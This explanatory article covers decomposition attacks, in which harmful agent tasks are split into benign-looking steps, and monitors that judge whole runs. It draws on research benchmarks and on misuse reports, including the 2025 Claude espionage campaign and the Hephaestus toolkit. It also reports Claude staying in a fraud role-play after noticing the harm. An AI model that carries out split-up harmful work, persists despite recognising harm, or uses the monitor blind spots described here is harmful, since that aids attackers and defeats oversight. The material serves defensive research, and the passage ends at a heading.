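# Catching harm in long AI agent runs whose steps each look harmless

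## How can a run be harmful when every step looks harmless?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in a loop. The model reads the record of the work so far, acts through a tool (searching the web, editing a file, starting another program), reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the job. Companies that sell access to agents forbid their use for crime, sabotage and weapons, and enforce the ban partly by inspecting what users ask and what agents do. Inspection works best when a single request or action is harmful, and much less well when someone leads an agent through a long series of ordinary tasks that add up to something the company would never have allowed. To catch such a series, someone has to judge the tasks together, without stopping the many people whose honest work looks much the same. Researchers have written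 about the problem since about 2023, and about agents in particular only more recently.

### Agents, runs and monitors

A step is one message or one tool call. A run, which some papers call a trajectory or a trace, is the ordered record of all an agent's steps on a task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) represents each message as a triple of sender, receiver and content, m_t = (s_t, r_t, c_t), and the run up to turn t as the sequence τ_t = (m_1, …, m_t). The sender matters because a run mixes the user's requests, the contents of web pages and emails, and what the agent writes and does.

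Long jobs involve more text than a model can read at once, a limit called its context window. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says an agent running in a loop keeps producing more material that could matter for the next turn. Developers therefore break long work into sessions, each with its own self-contained context. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Any continuity comes from outside the model, for instance from files that one session leaves for the next. Anthropic has used this method for coding work lasting several hours. A provider identifies a customer by an account, and one person can hold several accounts.

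A monitor is a separate system, often a second language model, that reads an agent's traffic and flags or stops what it classifies as harmful. It works independently of the agent's own training to refuse bad requests. Typically, it gives each step a suspicion score and flags steps that score above a threshold the operator chooses.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can miss harmful runs and flag harmless ones. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful.

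| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Most flagged runs are harmless, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, because only 1% of all runs are harmful. This share is called the base rate. If it were 0.1%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would drop below 2%.

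Accuracy alone doesn't show this. Google's teaching material on machine learning notes that when only 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The monitor in the table is less accurate, at 95%.

Recall, false-positive rate and precision all change when the operator moves the threshold. AUC (the area under a curve that plots recall against false-positive rate) does not depend on any one threshold. Google explains it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC does not guarantee a usable monitor, because the operator must still choose a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report recall with the false-positive rate held to 10%. They also object that the usual measures give full credit to a flag that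 comes after the damage. To address this, they mark a harm window in each harmful run, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal, and check whether the monitor's first flag falls inside it.

### What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into requests that each look acceptable and together achieve it. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, let h be a harmful intent and S = ⟨q_1, …, q_k⟩ the sequence of requests that a user makes. S is a decomposition attack when

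⋃ q_i ⊨ h, and q_i ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k,

where ⊨ stands for "can accomplish". Take three parts, A, B and C. A user who has all three has h, and a user who has only one of them does not. A filter that examines A and lets it through has made no mistake, because A alone is harmless and plenty of people want A for its own sake. The same holds for B and for C. Three correct verdicts produce a bad outcome, and a filter that was even better at judging single requests would return the same three verdicts.

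The definition requires only that no single request accomplish h, so a request can accomplish little and still reveal the user's harmful intent through its wording. Builders of test sets usually add the stricter condition that each part look benign on its own. The definition also doesn't settle how to interpret A and B without C. Those two parts may be strong evidence of h, or they may appear together in hundreds of legitimate projects. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty with dual-use work (work that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes).

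*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decomposition attacks from jailbreaks, with which they are easily confused, by the attacker's objective. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output itself and disguises the request so that the model's refusal training doesn't catch it. The attack either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the model's answer falls into a set of impermissible outputs, so an output filter has something to find. This is also true of jailbreaks that escalate over many turns, since they too end in an answer the provider forbids. A decomposition attack succeeds to the degree that the user ends up knowing, or having, what the provider meant to withhold, and it can succeed even when no answer in the record is forbidden.

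In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a tool's output, and the agent obeys it as though the user had sent it. The user may be innocent, in which case a monitor that checks only the user's requests for bad intent will find none.

How hard it is to detect a decomposition attack depends heavily on where its parts occur. If A, B and C all occur in one run, a single record contains the evidence. A whole-run monitor, which judges each new step in light of the run so far, can then at least in principle connect them. Pramod and colleagues test this setting.

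If one user asks for the parts of a harmful task in several sessions, no single session's record is enough to reveal the harm, but the account still links the records. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that defence then requires state, meaning a buffer of the user's past queries and responses that the monitor can reason over. A monitor that keeps this history is called a stateful monitor.

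When the work is spread across several accounts, even that link is gone, and the monitor has to infer from content alone that a handful of conversations, among perhaps millions, belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calls monitors that score one context at a time "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse. Companies have already reported such misuse in practice. When the parts go to models from different companies, no provider holds all the records.

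### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the argument goes back to *LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023). They modelled a safety filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. A complex text w can be written as w = S(e_1, …, e_n), where e_1, …, e_n are component expressions and S is the structure that determines how they fit together. (This S is a plan for assembly, not the sequence of requests above.) The filter can check every component, but if the user requests each one in a separate context, it never receives them together and never receives S. The paper named this technique "Mosaic Prompts" and cited a forerunner in Isaac Asimov's fiction, a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics by which several robots together harm a human, though each does something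 innocent as far as it can tell.

Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts is dangerous only when the parts give the user knowledge or labour they lack, and the user knows, or can learn, how to join them. Every text can be split into letters, for example, and no useful model could refuse to print letters. But as the 2023 paper points out, a user who could assemble the letters into a forbidden text would have to know the text already, and so would gain nothing from them. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question, which the paper leaves to case-by-case study.

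It also doubted, in only a few lines, that filters examining several inputs and outputs at once would escape the problem. It recommended treating the matter as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. That seems compatible with the later work on monitors, since a monitor could still catch most attempts even if no filter can guarantee safety.

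In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues measured the effect. They let a small language model question a larger one that had a safety filter on both its inputs and its outputs. The target was a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. If p_0 is the small model's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p_1 its confidence afterwards, the leakage is

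p_1 · log(p_1 / p_0).

The formula includes the first factor because a ratio alone would be misleading. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker with an answer worth acting on. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

On the biology questions, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an established jailbreak method. Decomposition also leaked more on the chemistry questions, but with one of the two attacking models the difference could easily be due to chance. It triggered the filters less often in every comparison. Multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of the ability to do harm, so these results are stronger evidence about the filters than about anyone's ability to make weapons.

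The same paper considers a provider that limits the leakage from each answer to ε, using a defence that cannot consult the history because the user may start a fresh context each time. Over k answers, the total leakage can reach kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, so the provider has to shrink ε as k grows to hold the total steady. The simplest mechanism it analyses answers with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, which reduces the model's expected value to honest users to a fraction t of what it was. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that safety of this sort always reduces usefulness. The result can also be read as a case for memory, though they don't quite put it that way, because a defence without a history cannot distinguish a user's twentieth related question from a first one and so has to restrict everyone.

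Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, dropped the assumption that a single model supplies all the parts. Their attacker chooses a model and a prompt at every turn, and succeeds if any output passes a test for the harmful property. They paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly comply but lack the skill. One experiment asked for program code with a deliberate security flaw, in 300 variants. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, but neither got much above 3% alone, even when the researchers split the task and gave every part to the same model. The gain was smaller in other pairings. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus. One language model wrote the test questions and another graded the answers, so the gaps between conditions are more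 trustworthy than the absolute rates.

None of this required Opus to produce anything harmful, and the risk would remain even if nobody could jailbreak it. Jones and colleagues infer that testing each model separately cannot show that it is safe to release. A provider monitoring its own model may therefore have records of only the harmless part of the work.

### Whole tasks and split tasks

Those experiments concerned answers, scripts and images. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied agents that act in a test environment with working databases, file storage, code repositories and chat. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Seven agents received each task both as one request and as a sequence of parts (six on average). The researchers erased the conversation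 after each part, so only the agent's changes to the environment carried over.

They first checked that the parts look harmless. Three guard models, small models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, labeled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign when given each one in isolation. Human labels on a sample of 150 agreed with the guard models at least 94% of the time.

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and 1.8% of the split ones. If anything, the scoring overstates how often agents refused split tasks, since declining any one part counted as refusing the task. The six agents fully carried out at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split ones.

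When split tasks failed, refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent, and errors in operating the software accounted for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading through the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking rather than safety training. They also ran a control with a small Llama model that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It accepted all 253 whole tasks and completed none. A weak model that doesn't refuse is evidently no substitute for a capable one, which gives an attacker a reason to split a task so that a capable model will accept it.

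The effect is large partly because Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split cleanly into separate steps. The drop in refusals was smaller on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. There, refusal rates for the three agents they compared fell from 20.3–54.5% to 7.4–24.4%. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of DecompBench, and no category covers laboratory science. They also ran the larger agents only once.

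The erased conversations matter most for monitoring because no agent could see the earlier requests when it decided on the next one. The low refusal rates therefore describe work spread over separate sessions or accounts. DecompBench tested the agents' own refusals but not a monitor that sees the whole run, so it doesn't show how many of the 253 tasks a reader of the complete record would have recognised as harmful.

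## What do recorded cases of misuse show?

DecompBench measured what agents do in a test environment. Evidence that real attackers split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned and from files that security researchers have recovered from attackers' computers. Together, these sources establish that this kind of misuse happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is or how much the splitting helped the attackers.

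### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attempts succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

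The attackers had written software that broke each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation, and no instance was told the wider purpose. The software tracked the results and selected the next step. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests.

*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a December 2025 hearing. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in its models, testified there that the group had spread the work over a network of many accounts. He said the parts often seemed benign and formed a malicious pattern only when put together.

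Published accounts differ slightly on how Anthropic found the campaign. Brown and colleagues write in their paper on stateful monitoring that the company combined evidence from separate sessions. Graham testified in more detail that Anthropic runs several detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and pattern-matching rules of a kind that security teams use to spot malicious software. One of these systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them.

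Joining sessions was therefore part of the investigation, but it may not have raised the first alarm. Anthropic attributes that alarm to the "sustained nature of the attack" and doesn't specify whether the system that raised it had read one session or many. The attack's pace was conspicuous, with Claude receiving thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced this as thousands per second, and corrected it a day later.) But plenty of legitimate automated work is also fast, so pace alone would be a poor test.

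The alarm came after the attacks had begun. Anthropic does not say which successful intrusions came before it, so outsiders cannot tell how many an earlier alarm would have prevented. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

A month before that disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described simpler cases. In one, OpenAI says, a Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts and, when refused malicious code, asked for harmless-looking building blocks instead. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes OpenAI as writing that the actors it observed generally made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably used the results elsewhere. If so, even a monitor that linked all the sessions would have detected the components but not their assembly. OpenAI also found that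 the groups it bans increasingly appear to use several companies' models.

### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the technology company Cisco, published a study of prompt logs and other files that AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, had left on attackers' machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

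Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms, even though it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the system under attack, and models often accepted the claim without checking it. Splitting risky work across sessions and files was also effective. But Talos gives no count for either method and doesn't single out splitting as the most common. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, led with splitting, giving it more weight than the study does.

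The clearest example of splitting in the study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusion campaigns unattended over several months. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, none of which had the full objective. Only the combined records would have revealed a complete intrusion, because any one agent's record would have contained a fragment that could equally belong to an authorised security test. Talos found that the operators had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with almost no sign that a model had objected.

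In other cases, all the evidence appeared in one conversation, but it appeared late. A novice asked a model for software that floods servers with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model objected repeatedly when later messages suggested that the novice controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, presumably other people's, but by then it had already built the software's basic functions. A monitor reading the whole run could have caught this without data from other sessions, but to be of much use, it would have had to flag the cover story as doubtful before the model finished the tool.

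Refusals did not always stop the misuse either. When a model refused another operator's request, the operator switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work, and the first provider could no longer see the activity.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of its cyber cases and one fraud case are relevant to how much a single session can reveal. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels. Anthropic rarely says when its first alarm came, so the last column shows only how far each operation is known to have got.

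| Case | Within one session | Only in combination | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of spying tools (GTG-30006) | Ordinary web-development requests, besides some openly malicious ones | A set of surveillance tools and the pages to deliver them | Working tools, but no live operations through Claude |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007) | One subagent's share of a larger job | A campaign against roughly fifty organisations | Theft of student and citizen records |
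| French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Attack work under an innocent customer's credentials | One person behind traffic from several customers | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Dating-app company (GTG-15001) | Seemingly ordinary role-play | Thousands of invented people on apps that promised real ones | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

The Iranian case comes closest to a comparison, because the same actor tried both approaches. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the actor had split the work across later, smaller sessions, although the company gives no refusal rate for those. The actor also used free accounts across 16 separate organisations, so a monitor that kept each account's full history separately would still have had only pieces of the project.

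In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, a lead agent divided the work and sent the parts to many subagents at once. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. This presumably also gave a monitor more evidence, because a session that begins by loading stolen credentials is not harmless even when viewed alone.

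Stolen access keys made the hacktivist hard to trace, more than the division of tasks did. The campaign ran entirely on these keys for a month, and its traffic blended with that of the keys' owners. Account histories, which are supposed to link one person's sessions, therefore mixed the hacktivist's work with the owners'.

As in a decomposition attack, the harm done by the dating apps was hard to see in any single conversation. The instructions to Claude read like those of any companion app, and the fraud depended on advertising that appeared in none of the conversations. The apps don't fit the definition of a decomposition attack, though, because nobody was collecting parts of a forbidden answer. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noticed the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway.

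People have also split up harmful work outside hacking and fraud. A group in Yemen that wrote guidance software for rockets spread its work over multiple sessions so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group got as far as a test firing, which apparently failed. The report's biological cases pose a further difficulty because experts may disagree about whether the research is dangerous at all.

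Anthropic caught several of the influence operations in the same report earlier, and banned the accounts before the propaganda reached many people. It says it can see such campaigns while the operators are still writing the material. An agent that carries out an intrusion leaves no comparable gap between preparation and harm. The investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers, not a monitor.

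### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to warn other defenders, but it means that the proportion in the report that involve split-up tasks can't be used to estimate the proportion in misuse generally.

Larger collections have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported agent failures, cautions that its counts don't estimate how often incidents occur, because it samples disclosures rather than agent runs. Safeguards that work seldom appear in public reports, and for 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources give no information on how the safeguards performed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at how insurers might price the risks of agents, adds that companies that spend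 more on detection find more violations, so their ban figures partly reflect that spending. A rise in reported splitting could therefore mean that attackers are doing more of it, or that companies have become better at connecting the separate steps.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample is much larger than a handful of case studies, but it includes only people Anthropic caught. It leaves out anyone who split a task well enough to escape notice, which seriously limits what it can show about whether splitting works.

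The Talos logs fill part of that gap because they do not depend on a provider noticing anything. But they come from attackers careless enough to leave their files exposed, who probably rely on crude methods more than others do. This may be one reason Talos found so little sophistication. Anthropic's selection is biased the other way, towards elaborate and new cases. Splitting appears in both samples, so it is hard to explain as an artefact of either one.

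The 2025 espionage campaign has less independent corroboration than the number of documents about it suggests. The full report, the public post and the congressional testimony all come from Anthropic, and Brown and colleagues cite the company for their summary. Outsiders have no access to the sessions.

No provider or researcher has published what share of misuse is split into steps that each look harmless, or what share of that split misuse current systems catch. Both figures are needed to judge how much monitors need to combine evidence across steps. The base rate of misuse in real traffic is also unpublished, so the published cases cannot be used to estimate how many of a monitor's flags would be correct there.

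### Would simpler failures explain the cases?

In most of these cases the attackers combined several tactics. The espionage group divided its work into separate tasks and also lied about who it was, and Anthropic's full report calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Nobody has published a test of how Claude would have responded to the divided tasks without the lie, or to the whole task with the lie.

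Some of the Talos cases can be explained without the operator splitting up a harmful task. In one, a model warned that a mass-mailing scheme was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up to the site emailing them. The operator replied that they were former users. The model accepted this without proof and withdrew its objection, even though the dataset names it had already seen gave it reason to doubt the claim.

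DecompBench is better evidence about the effect of splitting itself than any real case, because it compared whole and split versions of the same tasks. The recorded cases show that attackers have discovered this method on their own and, in some operations, have done real damage with it.

The two failures need different remedies. A monitor that joins sessions can reassemble a divided task, but it cannot verify that a client authorised a security test, because the proof lies outside the record. Talos faced this problem with 64 sessions it recovered from one Portuguese-speaking operator, which contained signs of genuine consultancy work but also signs that some of it was unauthorised. A check within a single session can sometimes do more. In several conversations, models required a written scope or a link to a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) before continuing.

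Looking at tasks together can still make a false claim about their purpose less believable. Any one task in the espionage campaign was consistent with a defensive test, but simultaneous attacks on about thirty organisations, including government agencies in several countries, are much harder to explain that way.

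## How does a monitor read a whole run?

A monitor that reads the whole run can catch harm that a step-by-step check misses, because steps can reveal harm together even when none does alone.

### Evidence that exists only in combination

Suppose steps A and B each occur in 10% of harmless runs and 10% of harmful ones. In harmless runs the two steps are unrelated, so both occur in 1% of runs (10% of 10%). In harmful runs the plan needs both steps, so they always occur together, in 10% of runs.

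| Steps in the finished run | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Harmful ÷ harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| A without B | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| B without A | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 81% | 90% | 1.1 |

Step A is equally common in harmful and harmless runs, so judging it alone gives a monitor no information about whether the run is harmful. The same is true of step B, so adding the two separate scores doesn't help. But the pair is ten times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, finding both steps raises the probability of harm to about 1 in 100. In this example, an alarm before B arrives isn't justified, because A alone leaves the probability at 1 in 1,000.

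Pramod and colleagues describe the extreme case. Where h is the harmful intent, m_t the current message and τ_{t−1} the run before it, the attacker aims for messages such that

P(h | m_t) ≈ 0, but P(h | τ_{t−1}, m_t) → 1.

The pair in the table leaves far more doubt than this, and dual-use work probably resembles the table more often than the limit.

Splitting a harmful task into fragments can leave evidence of the attack in them. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) varied how much of that evidence each fragment showed. Monitors that judged fragments separately kept working as long as some evidence remained, and fell to chance level only when every fragment looked benign. Reading the whole run therefore matters most for attacks like those in DecompBench, whose fragments the guard models nearly always labelled benign.

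Evidence can also build up from steps that are each faintly suspicious. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm):

odds afterwards = odds before × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n,

where r_i is how many times likelier step i is in a harmful run than in a harmless one. Ten steps that are each 1.5 times likelier under harm multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. That sounds like a lot. But if only one run in 100,000 is harmful to begin with, the probability rises to just 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. It would take 29 such steps to make harm more likely than not, so weak signals alone will rarely justify stopping anyone when misuse is rare.

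The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent given whether the run is harmful, which real steps seldom are. If an agent is carrying out an authorised security test, that one fact explains all ten suspicious steps, and together they may be little more evidence of harm than one of them. Dependence can also make steps stronger evidence together than separately. For A and B, the formula gives 1 × 1 = 1, but the true ratio is 10. A monitor that only adds up each step's suspicion can therefore be far too confident that one run is harmful and miss the harm in another.

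One remedy is to model how the steps relate to one another. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, a system by Narayan and colleagues that applies a hidden Markov model to an agent's tool calls. The model treats the run as always being in one of six stages of a cyberattack, which nobody can observe directly. Each tool call changes the estimated probability of each stage, so the order of the calls matters as well as their number. Someone has to describe the stages beforehand, which is easier for network intrusions, a well-studied subject, than for harm in general.

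### Three choices in building a monitor

Most whole-run monitors use a language model, rather than an explicit formula, to weigh the evidence. Pramod and colleagues define any such monitor by three choices: its view (which parts of the run it receives), its cadence (when it gives a judgement) and its scoring function (how it turns what it receives into a number).

A monitor can read the current message, the entire run so far, or a selection, such as the user's messages and the tools' results without the agent's replies. Even the entire run records only what passed between the agent and its tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* points out that none of the run monitors it surveys combines this record with the operating system's own log of what the software did. These monitors depend on tools to describe their effects accurately.

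A monitor can raise an alarm only when it gives a judgement, so how often it judges limits how soon it can catch harm. It also affects how much the monitor has to read. In a run of 1,000 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads 1,000 messages in total. One that rereads the whole run so far at each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples that second total. Judging only every tenth message would cut it to 50,500, but an agent could then start and finish something harmful between two judgements. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference between rereading and reading once is usually smaller in practice, partly because few monitors judge every message.

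For the scoring function, Pramod and colleagues mostly asked a language model for two or three sentences of reasoning and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They averaged five answers where they could, which gives the operator more thresholds to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned one whole number per message. When it read the full history, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless runs, and the next threshold, 10, flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. If a monitor gives the top score to 15% of harmless runs, no threshold can bring its false-positive rate below 15% unless it flags nothing.

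Asking monitors to reason step by step before giving a score did not reliably improve detection. Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and its AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and its AUC fell slightly in all four comparisons.

### Four prompted designs

Pramod and colleagues compared four main designs that need no special training, only a different prompt and a different selection from the record.

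| Design | What the monitor receives | When it judges | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step | The agent's latest message | At each agent message | The action in that message |
| User's purpose | Everything so far | At every message, whoever sent it | Malicious intent in the tasks taken together |
| Action in context | Everything so far | At each agent message | The agent's latest action, in light of the rest |
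| Extract, then evaluate | The user's first message and quotations from the run | At each agent message | How suspicious the quotations are |

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives an example that shows how these designs differ. A user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice but authorises only a review. The agent then pays the right vendor the right amount. A monitor that receives only the current step has no basis for flagging the payment, because it looks ordinary on its own.

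Even with the full history, a monitor that scores the user's purpose may well give the run a low score, because that purpose is innocent. A monitor that scores the latest action in context is assessing what went wrong, and it has both facts it needs, the payment and the limits of the authorisation.

Both full-history designs separate harmful from harmless runs well in decomposition attacks, where the problem is the user's purpose. Their results differ on prompt injection, where judging the user's purpose does little better than guessing. Every injection test run contained the planted instruction, even when the agent ignored it, so a monitor that reacted to the instruction could not tell whether the agent had followed it.

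The two designs differ in the same way when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied the beginnings of harmful runs and had the agent decline at the point where the harm would have started. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the refusal message scored an average of 9.3 out of 10 under the purpose design and 1.0 under the action design. A refusal that mentions the user's apparent aim is further evidence of that aim, even though the agent won't carry it out. The right score depends on whether the operator wants to find dangerous users or stop dangerous actions.

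The extract-then-evaluate design uses two model calls. An extractor reads the run so far and copies out at least five passages that bear on how suspicious the agent is. An evaluator then scores those passages from 0 to 100 without seeing the run itself. Pramod and colleagues adapted this from work by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when given less to read. Quoting word for word prevents the extractor from paraphrasing a detail into something milder or worse, but the extractor can still leave a passage out. If the invoice user said in a later message that the job was only a review, and the extractor didn't quote that message, the payment would again look ordinary to the evaluator.

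### Compressing a long record

As a run grows, its record eventually exceeds the model's context window, and the monitor has to leave something out. If it keeps notes only on steps that look suspicious by themselves, it can lose evidence that matters later. In the example of A and B, A is no more likely in a harmful run than in a harmless one, so the monitor would discard it. When B arrives, the monitor no longer has A and misses the pair's tenfold ratio. A summary therefore has to keep whatever might matter in light of later steps, though nobody knows at the time what that will be.

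Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried to avoid choosing too early. (Mittapalli and colleagues have given the same name to a different monitor.) TRACE waits for the complete run and has two parts, a Compressor and a Reader, both built on the same language model. The Compressor reads the run followed by 16 extra inputs, q_1 to q_16, whose values it learns in training. The model's internal states at those 16 positions form a compact representation S. The Reader then takes the original run with S attached to the end, and a simple classifier turns its final internal state, h_end, into a probability that the run is unsafe:

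S = Compressor(run, q_1, …, q_16)

p = σ(w · h_end(run, S)),

where w is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data label only whole runs as safe or unsafe, so the Compressor has to work out for itself which combinations of steps predict the label. S is closer to an index than a summary, since the Reader still has the full text and can use details that S leaves out.

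Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and with MAGE, a monitor that keeps notes in a fixed-size memory (512 tokens in this test, or a few hundred words). TRACE had the highest accuracy on all three main benchmarks with all four underlying models. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 91.6% against MAGE's 83.1% on ASSEBench, 92.1% against 90.9% on Pre-Ex-Bench, and 93.4% against 92.6% on R-Judge.

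The R-Judge figures are weak evidence about long runs. R-Judge records average only two or three turns, and *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* found that a classifier given only a record's length reached an AUC of 0.94 on them. The classifier fell to chance when harmful and harmless records were matched for length.

In a smaller test that is closer to the problem of A and B, Hong and colleagues sorted long texts from another benchmark, LongSafety, by how the evidence of harm was distributed. All figures in the table are percentages.

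| Where the evidence lies | Fine-tuned model, accuracy | MAGE, accuracy | TRACE, accuracy | TRACE, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most three telling passages in a long benign text | 57.2 | 61.3 | 70.1 | 61.3 |
| An early cue and a consequence at least four turns later | 54.1 | 51.8 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
| Passages that are unsafe only in combination | 51.5 | 49.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 |

MAGE's notes seem to help when a few passages are suspicious on their own, but they don't help when a passage becomes important only later, as expected from the argument about A and B. The margins of error for the two older methods are around five points, so the small differences between them could be due to chance, but TRACE's lead over both is too large for chance to explain. TRACE still missed about four in ten of the texts that were unsafe only in combination, the group most like a decomposition attack.

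In a separate test of length, as the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, the share of cases handled safely fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE. Hong and colleagues built these texts by adding paragraphs from most to least relevant, so the test measures resistance to padding more than the ability to find clues scattered through a record. The texts are also short compared with the record of an agent that has worked for hours.

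Like the other methods in the comparison, TRACE could read at most 32,000 tokens of the original run, and the 16 extra positions don't help with anything beyond that. It gives one verdict on a complete run, which suits a later audit better than stopping an agent midway. Hong and colleagues leave a version that updates during the run to future work. TRACE took 183 milliseconds per judgement, not much more than the fine-tuned model's 155, but needed about twice the memory.

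TRACE makes errors in both directions. In one run, an agent sped up a factory assembly line without any safety check, and TRACE passed it as safe. TRACE also flagged a run as unsafe when the agent had only inspected a malicious file and correctly identified it, which is routine work for a security researcher's agent.

A reviewer can check quotations against the run and read notes to see whether they are fair, but nobody can read a compact representation made of numbers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes auditing harder where the stakes are high.

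### Reading a model's internal states

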